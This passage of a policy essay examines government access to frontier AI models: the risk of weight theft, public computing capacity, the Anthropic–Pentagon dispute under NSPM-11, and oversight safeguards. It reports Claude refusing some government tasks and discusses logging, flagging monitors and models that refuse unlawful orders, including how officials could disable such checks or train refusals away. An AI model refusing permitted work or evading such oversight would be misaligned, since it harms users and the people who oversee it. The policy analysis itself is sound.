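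Those arrangements are for inspection, and operational access would be harder. To analyse intelligence in the room, officials would have to bring secret material into a private company's building. Weaknesses in the company's security would endanger the government's secrets as well as the company's. The room would also need enough chips for the job, and scanning a whole country's networks from a single room would be slow.

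If the government has its own copy of the weights, it can keep secret material in its own buildings, but it is fully responsible for protecting that copy and the copy of each new model. The government may already hold copies of released models. GenAI.mil is supposed to offer models at every classification level, and the most secret networks are normally isolated from the internet, so the models would have to run inside them.

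Government systems are not always secure. In November 2026 the FBI was investigating a suspected breach of its national crime database, which police across the country use. It would be the second reported intrusion into an FBI system in a few months (Stevenson, 2026, *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach*). President Trump later acknowledged the hack (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear*). A database that thousands of police forces can search is far more exposed than one isolated facility with a small staff, so the breach is a better reason to worry about government accounts on a developer's service than about a well-guarded copy of the weights.

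### Could government help make theft less likely?

Supporters of access can reply that the weights are not very safe where they are now. In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report, in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND that measures how well a developer protects its weights. Level 3 is enough to keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3.

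*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes an earlier incident, in which the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking control of two employee accounts. Hacktron reportedly reached the company's internal code and proposed a harmless change to prove it. Stealing the weights could be harder, since a company may guard them more closely than its code, but a foreign intelligence service would have more time and money than a startup.

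Governments know things about foreign hackers that companies don't, and can help vet staff and test defences. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls on Washington to treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility and no longer as a private business decision. The NSA specialists embedded with Anthropic show that some cooperation of this kind is already possible.

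Government help with security could outweigh the risk of a second copy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weights have a 20% chance per year of being stolen from the developer and a 5% chance of being stolen from a government facility, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.80 × 0.95), or 24%. If government help halves the developer's risk to 10%, the total falls to 14.5%, which is lower than the 20% risk before the government had a copy. Help would have to bring the developer's risk below about 16% to offset the risk from the extra copy.

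But the developer's risk would fall further, to 10%, if the government gave the same help without taking a copy. The benefit comes from the help, which does not require any right to use the model. Access might make officials more willing to help, since they would be protecting something they relied on, but it does not guarantee that they will. American agencies relied on the telephone networks for their wiretaps, yet CISA kept the 2022 report on those networks from the public for four years, and according to Gallagher the government did not act on its findings.

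The total risk of theft would also rise if more governments received copies. Ten facilities, each with a 5% annual risk, would together have a 40% chance of at least one theft a year. As developers improve their own security, government copies would account for more of the remaining risk. If a developer had cut its own risk to 2%, sharing the weights with one facility at 5% would raise the total to about 7%.

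The firmest form of access therefore also adds most to the risk of theft. For most government work, a service with a good contract is probably the better choice. Officials could use a secure room for sensitive work with internal models that developers do not want to connect to outside accounts. A government copy is easiest to justify for a system that must keep running even if the developer is hostile or its own network is down. Even then, an older model might be enough, and its theft would do less damage. A law could also require any facility that receives weights to meet a higher level on RAND's scale than the developers now do, and require someone outside the agency to check that it does. The August framework reportedly requires high-security environments for models under review, but outsiders can't tell what standard those environments must meet.

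## Is access enough without public capacity? The record in supercomputing

A government's copy of a model is useless without enough chips to run it and people who know how to use it. Even when the developer runs the model, agencies have to pay for the service and fit it into their work. The US government faced the same problem with supercomputers. For decades it had many of the world's fastest machines, and it used them well because it also paid for specialist staff and regular replacements.

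### Weapons designers and code-breakers

Some of the first customers for fast computers were nuclear weapons designers and codebreakers. The US Army paid for ENIAC, which started work in 1945, to calculate the paths of artillery shells, but its first big job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The Navy's codebreakers got the Atlas computer in 1950, and its maker later offered a version to other customers. In the early 1960s, IBM delivered its Stretch computer to Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and an extended version called Harvest to the NSA.

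Government agencies often ordered supercomputers that didn't exist yet, so suppliers designed them with government work in mind. The agencies didn't need a guarantee of parity, because manufacturers had little use for the machines themselves and strong reasons to sell them. An AI developer, by contrast, may want to keep its best model because it can speed up the developer's own research. The history of supercomputing is therefore little help in working out how a government could obtain such a model. It is more useful for understanding what a state needs once it has access.

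Los Alamos received the first Cray-1 supercomputer in 1976 with almost no software. Programmers at the weapons laboratories wrote an operating system for it and adapted their simulations to it. A customer without such staff could have done very little with the same machine.

Simulation became more important after the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, began to check ageing weapons by computer and bought a series of ever faster machines to do it. Intel built one of them for Sandia, another weapons laboratory, and it was the first computer to pass a trillion calculations a second.

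The US government also tried to keep fast computers from its rivals by requiring export licences for machines above a set processing speed. From 1996 the limit for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia was 2,000 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers soon approached that speed, and officials had to keep raising the limit. By 2002 the limit was 190,000 million, 95 times as high. Since 2022 the government has used similar performance measures to restrict AI chip exports.

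Export controls can slow a rival, but they don't give the government any computing power. Officials had to understand the market well enough to revise even a simple limit on processing speed. The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 will need similar revision, and hacking ability is harder to measure than processing speed.

### How companies overtook the laboratories

The public sector's lead in AI computing disappeared within about six years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents data on some 500 machines that could train large AI models. In 2019 companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in the dataset, and governments and universities owned about 60%. By early 2025 companies had about 80% and the public sector about 15%, with joint projects making up the rest.

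The exact shares are uncertain because the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true shift may be larger. The figures also end in March 2025, before much of the recent spending on data centres.

A government can invest heavily in computing and still fall far behind companies. Epoch AI, a research group that worked on the study, found that the public sector's total computing power grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, against 2.7 for companies. Over six years, those rates give a 34-fold increase for the public sector and a 387-fold increase for companies.

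The leading machines show the same change. In 2019 the leader was Summit, at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, with hardware that cost about $200 million in 2025 prices. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had more than 50 times Summit's performance and hardware that cost about $7 billion. Pilz and colleagues attribute the change to a cycle in which better AI attracted investment, which paid for larger machines, which produced better AI.

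Public computing capacity matters even if a government has a right to the weights of every internal model. Frontier, a newer Oak Ridge machine that led the field in 2022 and 2023, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus. An agency with Frontier could run the developer's model, but far fewer copies at once than a company with a machine like Colossus could.

Pilz and colleagues point out that public bodies can also rent time on company machines through cloud services. The US government has begun to combine renting with ownership.

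### The Genesis Mission

The main American effort to rebuild public capacity is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade by connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers, experiments and data with AI.

In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, and the Department of Energy named the first 278 projects (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). By October the first-year total was 297 (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). The federal sum is large for a science programme but less than the estimated hardware cost of Colossus alone.

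Companies and other partners have promised a further $800 million or more, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Much of this is in kind, including computing credits, cloud services and access to AI models. Microsoft's share is $60 million. Burt reports that $40 million of it is credit that researchers can spend over three years on AI and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The rest pays for engineering and support. When such credits run out, a laboratory that has built its work around the service has to pay for it or rebuild elsewhere.

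The department had already signed agreements with 24 organisations in December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Reuters (2025) reported that the chip company NVIDIA would supply computing platforms and models for scientific simulation. None of the announced terms gives the laboratories a right to the developers' internal models.

It is less clear how much of the money is new. On the day of the $5 billion announcement, the president's science adviser said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The mission's director, Darío Gil, rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If public AI capacity does grow at the expense of other science, the government could have fewer scientists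 to use its improved tools.

Other agencies are building capacity too. The National Science Foundation has set up a centre to give researchers more computing power for AI, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026). That could help outside researchers, who would need chips as well as models if they were to share in access.

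### Owning and renting

Public and private capacity have become harder to separate, as the laboratories' new machines show. Los Alamos will get two, called Mission and Vision, in 2027 and 2028. NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile, says that Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build them on an NVIDIA platform and that the laboratory is helping to design them. NVIDIA is also helping the Argonne laboratory build two machines with the same technology that the large AI companies use.

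Oak Ridge has gone further towards renting by leasing a machine called Lux under a partnership with the chip company AMD, but the laboratory's own staff operate the machine, and the laboratory provides the space, power and cooling. GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026) quotes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, as saying that "the government is not going to design the new biggest machines" or build them.

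Government laboratories have nearly always bought their machines from companies, so Wright's statement is less of a break from the past than it sounds. But the laboratories possessed those machines and had staff who understood them. Oak Ridge keeps most of that with Lux, because a supplier can't easily shut down a computer in someone else's building. An agency that only sends requests to a developer's service has neither the machine nor the model, and its staff may learn little about how either works.

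A government can own the computer, the model's weights, both or neither. A leading supercomputer remains useful for several years, but a model's weights can fall behind within months. A government that bought the computer would therefore still need a contract for each new set of weights.

A government that rents computers can start sooner, switch suppliers and avoid being stuck with outdated chips. Owning enough machines for the busiest week would be wasteful for a tax office whose workload varies through the year. Owning makes more sense for work that is secret or can't be interrupted, which can also justify a government copy of the weights.

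### What a thousand officials would cost

Parity with a developer's staff also means using the model as much as they do. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, an official working 250 days a year would use $600,000 of AI annually, and 1,000 officials would use $600 million.

That is far beyond the means of the bodies that now test models. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $11 million this year. The president has requested $28 million for next year, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year. The table lists this as $80 million because ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) rounds CAISI's budget to $10 million and puts the British budget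 at about eight times that.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. If the United States spent the same share of its total budget on such a body as Britain does, it would spend $850 million.

| Annual budget | Amount | Officials whose AI use it would cover, with nothing left for salaries |
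|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | $11 million | 18 |
| CAISI, requested for 2027 | $28 million | 47 |
| UK AISI | About $80 million | 133 |
| CAISI with all its tasks funded, IFP estimate | $84 million | 140 |
| CAISI at Britain's share of public spending | $850 million | 1,417 |

The AI would also cost more than the people using it. IFP estimates that one technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. It budgets 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing, or roughly $30,000 per technical employee. At OpenAI's rate, that would last about twelve working days.

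The $600 million figure is rough because it uses a median, and if some researchers use far more than their colleagues, the average cost per person will be higher. But most officials need far less AI than this for their work. Someone who drafts regulations might have a model read thousands of public comments one week and barely use it the next. American agencies can also get OpenAI's released models at half the normal price, which would reduce the bill to $300 million, but the offer doesn't cover internal models.

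Falling prices may help governments less than they seem to. The price of a given level of ability falls quickly, so a department could expect to pay less to repeat last year's work. But parity means using the newest models, and developers' staff may respond to lower prices by using more, so a department trying to keep up with OpenAI's researchers could not count on its costs falling.

Whether $600 million is a lot depends on who pays. It is about 70% of the president's requested budget for all of NIST, CAISI's parent body. But the Pentagon would spend that much in a little over six hours under its proposed 2026 budget, which IFP calculates at about $95 million an hour.

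This is a problem for anyone who wants to share access beyond the executive. If a law gave every public body the same right to use internal models but no extra money, the military and intelligence agencies could use that right fully, but the bodies meant to check them could not. An audit team of 50 would need $30 million a year for AI at OpenAI's rate, more than the president has requested for CAISI. The team could manage with much less if it used the best models only for difficult cases.

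### Finding and keeping staff

CAISI has had trouble with staffing as well as money. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head, according to ABC News. It has also lost other staff.

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI still has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment. The same article argues that CAISI's evaluations have had little influence because neither federal agencies nor companies have any legal duty to act on them. Hiring more staff would not create that duty.

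UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include people who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its budget gives it an advantage over CAISI in hiring, and its leadership has been steadier. CAISI also has a smaller pool of candidates, because NIST says employees must be American citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco. Security may justify the citizenship rule, but many leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign.

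Higher pay would help, up to a point. IFP bases its estimate on a salary of about $195,000, near the top of the normal federal scale, and says senior researchers would need more. But the government can't match the shares that frontier developers offer. It can offer public service, work with secret information, and unusual problems. Access to the best models might also persuade some candidates who would otherwise have to join a company to use them.

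Congress has shown some interest in a larger CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish it in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That is more than IFP's estimate and about nine times the present budget. This amount would pay for a strong inspection body but not for anything close to parity across the government.

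### Government-held weights and joint development

Some proposals would give the state more than access. In the simplest, agencies would run models whose weights they hold themselves. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are the best way for a government to control its own AI, because a vendor can't take them back. An agency could adapt a published model to secret work without anyone's permission.

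The argument about control is sound. Grogan's claim that open models have reached frontier performance is much more doubtful, since the best ones are still months behind. He also says that most of the leading open reasoning models come from China, which would make American agencies wary of using them for secret work. He acknowledges that models go out of date and that retraining them at frontier scale is extremely expensive. A government that relied on open models would have secure access to a weaker model, which is enough for many tasks but isn't parity.

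Grogan also expects military and intelligence AI to diverge permanently from commercial AI, with abilities that the public can't see, measure or govern. That would be more likely if agencies trained and ran models on their own machines. Outsiders could no longer judge what the government's AI could do from what companies sold.

Joint development is a much larger step. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted in July 2025) proposes that the United States, allied democracies and leading companies build frontier models together. The partners would share the cost of very large computing clusters in the United States, protected by its security services. Belfield compares this with the F-35 fighter programme, in which a private contractor leads, allies pay part of the cost and the United States gets the first and greatest benefit.

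The project would start with a pilot. Companies would already have bought the current generation of chips, so the partners would order the next generation in advance. If the pilot worked, they would invest more and eventually bring the remaining frontier projects into the partnership. The government would then have access as a developer, and would not need a right to use someone else's model.

Belfield ranks this allied project against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse. The national project comes first on security but last on peacefulness and resistance to misuse, because it would concentrate power in one state. The private project comes first only on feasibility, where the allied one comes last. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to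 an unsettled debate.

He acknowledges several drawbacks. Shared decisions could lead to deadlock, so the United States would probably keep the final say. Washington might also not want to share the results at all. More partners would give spies more chances. Strict security would require intrusive vetting and work in windowless rooms, which could slow research and drive staff away. The F-35 is also notorious for delays and cost overruns, and a frontier model that arrived two years late would be of little use.

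Combining all the frontier projects would also leave nobody outside with a comparable model, which is a weakness of the plan for those who trust competition to restrain both companies and governments. The plan would also have to attract companies that already have investors and customers. Belfield thinks buying them would cost trillions of dollars, so he wants them to join willingly and share the profits. That may have been more plausible in 2024 than now, when they can pay for their own clusters.

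### Which should come first?

One could draw two opposite conclusions from this record. The first is that access is of little use without capacity, so governments should spend on chips and staff before they ask for internal models. CISA's experience supports this, since the agency had full access to Mythos Preview before it had clear parameters for using it. So does the slow adoption of AI in civilian agencies, which could already buy better tools than they use. NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to buy models faster, but that does little for an office with nobody to set them up.

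The other is that access builds capacity. People learn what a model can do by working with it, and skilled staff are more likely to join an organisation that has the best tools. For example, programmers at Los Alamos learned to use the Cray-1 by writing the software it lacked. AI should make such learning easier than it was in 1976, because a model can write much of the software and explain how to use it.

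But Los Alamos already had people who knew how to program fast computers and a demanding problem for them to work on, and the Cray added to that capability. Nothing in that history suggests that a department without such people would have acquired them just by getting a Cray. AI lowers the skill needed to get an answer much more than the skill needed to notice that the answer is wrong.

It therefore makes most sense to give access first to small teams that already have the skills, and to extend it as other agencies hire people and find uses for it. Twenty specialists at OpenAI's rate would cost $12 million a year, which even a fairly small agency could afford if Congress provided the money. The specialists could also find out which tasks need an internal model and which a public one does just as well. If lawmakers guaranteed parity to the whole government at once, they would have to guess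 which tasks those were, and they would add to the risk of theft by giving access to offices that weren't ready to use it.

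## Would governments misuse the access, and can rules prevent it?

Officials with the skills and computing power to use frontier models could also misuse them. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether a supplier may rule out some uses in advance. The dispute is the best evidence so far of what a supplier's refusal can achieve.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of it undisputed. By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its rules for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But the military rules had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare,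 in which AI could choose and attack a target without a human decision.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a different reason for each. He argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can already collect a great deal about people, from social media posts to gun permits, and that AI could make that power far more useful against civilians. He objected to the use in weapons because Claude, he argued, was not reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could be grave. Better models could eventually be reliable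 enough, but they would also make surveillance more powerful, which would strengthen his first objection.

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what it may do, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. A senior official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the two categories had large grey areas, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a company or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He was also alarmed that the armed forces had no alternative to Claude, which was the only model authorised for classified work until early 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

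On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential. Amodei refused publicly two days after the meeting.

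### The supply-chain designations

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Treasury and several other agencies dropped Claude within days. But Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

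The government later backed away from the broadest version of the ban. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

Anthropic objected to a supply-risk label normally reserved for companies from hostile countries, but did not claim a right to the Pentagon's business. Its lawyer argued that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

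### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had exceeded their powers under the law they relied on, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system.

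Much of her reasoning concerned what Anthropic could physically do. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But the evidence showed that once a model was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not access it, alter it, shut it down or see what officials asked it. The government backed away from the claim and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

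On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), under the other law, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

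The judges were partly looking at different models. Lin concentrated on the copy the Pentagon already had, which could not change. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas was equally interested at the appeal hearing in the model the military would need three months later, because by then AI would be "totally different". A buyer of AI depends on what the developer puts in the next version, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, so they have a chance to find unwelcome restrictions.

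Some of the incidents also look less serious in detail. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the military operation when talking to a contractor, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

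The vote was 2 to 1, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. At the hearing, she had said that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

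It had not announced a decision by 20 November. As of early December, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under one law, even though Lin found its designation under the other illegal. Neither ruling gives the government a right to use Claude on its own terms. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether he could have compelled Anthropic to supply Claude.

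### What NSPM-11 changed

In June, while both cases were under way, Trump turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy. For AI systems that military missions depend on, Section 2(c) of the White House memorandum NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to prevent the system's use, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

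The word "capability" makes section 2(c) demanding, because a developer that runs a model on its own machines can still switch it off after promising not to. Read strictly, the section would require agencies to run important models on machines the developer can't control, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

It is less clear whether the section forbids rules of use. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons was only a contract term, which the company had no technical means of enforcing. An official could still argue that a company able to sue over a breach can "prevent use". Refusals trained into a model fit the wording better, since they can stop a task.

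As a penalty, section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policies in section 2. Agencies can do so for default, when the supplier has failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors. One refusal should not trigger the rule, but refusing the same use in every negotiation might. An agency that badly needs a supplier can grant a waiver of up to a year, but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

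Section 2(d) also limits the government. It bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable. But these limits are much weaker than the ones on companies, because the memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that breaks them and section 7 gives nobody a right to enforce them in court.

The memorandum also replaced a Biden-era policy that came with a more detailed framework. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) notes that the old framework prohibited certain uses, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. The public text of NSPM-11 contains nothing similar, though it provides for a classified annex that could include undisclosed limits.

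### What a guarantee would take away

A supplier can refuse to sign a contract, train its model to refuse certain tasks, or withdraw the model later. Under guaranteed access, it can't withdraw the model at will. If a statute compels it to supply the model, it can't refuse to sign either. If agencies are also entitled to a version without safeguards, the supplier loses all three options.

The public might lose little protection if developers could no longer refuse governments access. Anthropic's refusal did not leave the Pentagon without AI, because OpenAI announced a deal within hours. McNamee relayed a Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude in its campaign against Iran after the ban. Anthropic also had little chance of catching a breach of its rules, since it could not see the Pentagon's requests.

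The refusal did make the dispute public and force officials to defend their conduct in court. It also caused a delay, because staff had to remove Claude from each system separately and any replacement needed security approval, as Scientific American explains. Such a refusal is more useful for alerting the public than for stopping the government. A company legally required to supply its model could still alert the public by protesting openly, unless the order was secret, as Britain's notice to Apple was.

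Supporters of the Pentagon reply that a company should not have this power. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who backed the government in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Voters can replace a president and members of Congress, but not Amodei. Another company might set far less sympathetic limits, such as refusing to let its model help defend an ally. Amodei accepts part of this argument, and said in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

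The democratic argument is persuasive about who should decide, but "any lawful use" doesn't ensure that elected lawmakers do. If Congress has not legislated on a new use of AI, the executive's own lawyers judge whether it is lawful, often in secret. For example, the Pentagon controls autonomous weapons mainly through its own directive, which it could rescind at any time. NSPM-11 ordered an update of that directive within 90 days. The democratic argument is therefore a good reason for Congress to set limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, but it gives little reason to treat the lack of a law as permission, especially if the asymmetry argument is right that equal AI would make a state much stronger than any company.

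### The school in Minab

The war with Iran shows how hard it is to establish what military AI has done. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Palantir's Maven, a military system for finding and ranking targets, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to the Washington Post's sources, Claude was part of Maven.

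Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). According to an article in The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

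The strike killed children, and American forces used an AI targeting system in the campaign, but it has not been established that Maven or Claude picked out the school, ranked it as a target or described it wrongly. More than 1,000 targets in a day is over 40 an hour, which could leave little time to check each one. But many people can check targets at the same time, and planners may have prepared some of them long before the war.

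Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would clearly have prevented the strike. If a person approved the target, the strike was not fully autonomous warfare, and the surveillance rule protected only Americans. Limits on the worst uses of AI do little to prevent careless use in a permitted operation. To address careless use, investigators need a record of what the system showed its users, how old its information was and who checked it.

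### Safeguards and who could override them

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes rules that would not depend on a supplier's goodwill. It notes that companies are badly placed to police government use, because contracts often forbid them to retain any data. The table lists the paper's main proposals along with three other safeguards: inspectors general, buying from several suppliers, and rules against partisan use.

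| Safeguard | Misuse it could catch | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|
| Retained logs | Unlawful surveillance, political targeting and careless use, after the event | Officials who work outside the logged system |
| Inspectors general | Abuse within an agency, including its secret programmes | The president, by dismissing them |
| Access for the legislature | Abuse that an agency's leaders want to hide | An executive that withholds records, or a majority that prefers not to look |
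| Models that refuse unlawful orders | Clearly illegal orders, before anyone carries them out | Whoever can retrain or replace the model |
| Limits on each commander's weapons | A commander acting alone | Whoever controls the authorisation system |
| Several suppliers | A hidden loyalty or fault in one company's model | Officials who choose which model gets the task |
| Rules against partisan use | Investigations or propaganda aimed at opponents | Prosecutors who decline to act, or a president who issues pardons |

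Logs are the most important safeguard because several others depend on them. Forethought wants agencies to log their use of AI comprehensively and the law to treat those logs as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. Software would flag suspicious activity to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. Some of this software may already exist. The government's version of Claude recorded a risk score for each request, although Anthropic could not see the scores and the system could not block anything.

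Automated flagging could keep review manageable. If an agency's AI handled a million tasks a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would have 100 false alarms a day, which a small team could check. But the agency must not be able to adjust the software itself, or it could stop the software from flagging abuses the agency's leaders had ordered.

Inspectors general work inside agencies, so they are more likely than outsiders to have the clearances and contacts to investigate a secret programme. But they are easy to remove, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. The defence secretary can also legally halt some of the Pentagon inspector general's inquiries on national security grounds. Forethought proposes giving the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, more capacity to audit AI used in national security. The president cannot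 dismiss its head, but the office needs the executive branch's cooperation to see classified records.

Giving the legislature access would help it interpret those records, and Forethought also wants national security whistleblowers to be free to talk to Congress. Neither measure helps much if the majority doesn't want to investigate. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings on NSPM-11, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, but one senator cannot compel an agency to answer.

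Automation removes the check that people provide when they refuse unlawful orders, and models that refuse such orders would replace it. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented something worse. A law-following AI would also weigh orders against the law, but its designers would have to decide which laws it must follow and how sure it must be that an order breaks them before it refuses. A model that refused whenever it had a slight doubt would be useless in a war. Forethought's more modest alternative is a model that refuses only to help undermine the constitutional order, though even this can be hard to judge.

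The appeals court majority counted restrictions built into Claude as evidence of a supply-chain risk, so a developer that trained a model to refuse illegal orders could give the Pentagon a reason to exclude it. Congress could solve this by requiring such refusals in the models the government buys. An agency with its own copy of the weights might still train the refusals away, so the law would also need to forbid that and let outsiders test the copy.

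For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorise their use, restricting where they can operate, and capping the force that one person can command. If an army had 10,000 armed drones and no officer could control more than 100, a plotter would need 100 officers to control them all. The cap would offer little protection if a single administrator could change it.

Having several suppliers protects the government's access to AI much better than it protects the public from misuse of that access. NSPM-11 requires agencies to bring in models from multiple vendors, which makes it less likely that one company's fault or refusal will disable a mission. But it also gives officials more chances to find a company that will agree to an abusive request. If each supplier independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would agree would rise from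 20% with one supplier to about 49% with three (1 − 0.8³). Having several suppliers would restrain officials only if the most dangerous actions needed approval from models made by different companies.

Rules against partisan use have to cover what officials do with a model as well as the model's own opinions. Trump has ordered agencies to use AI that is ideologically neutral, and Forethought wants such a requirement in statute. But officials can still use a perfectly neutral model to audit a list of the president's critics.

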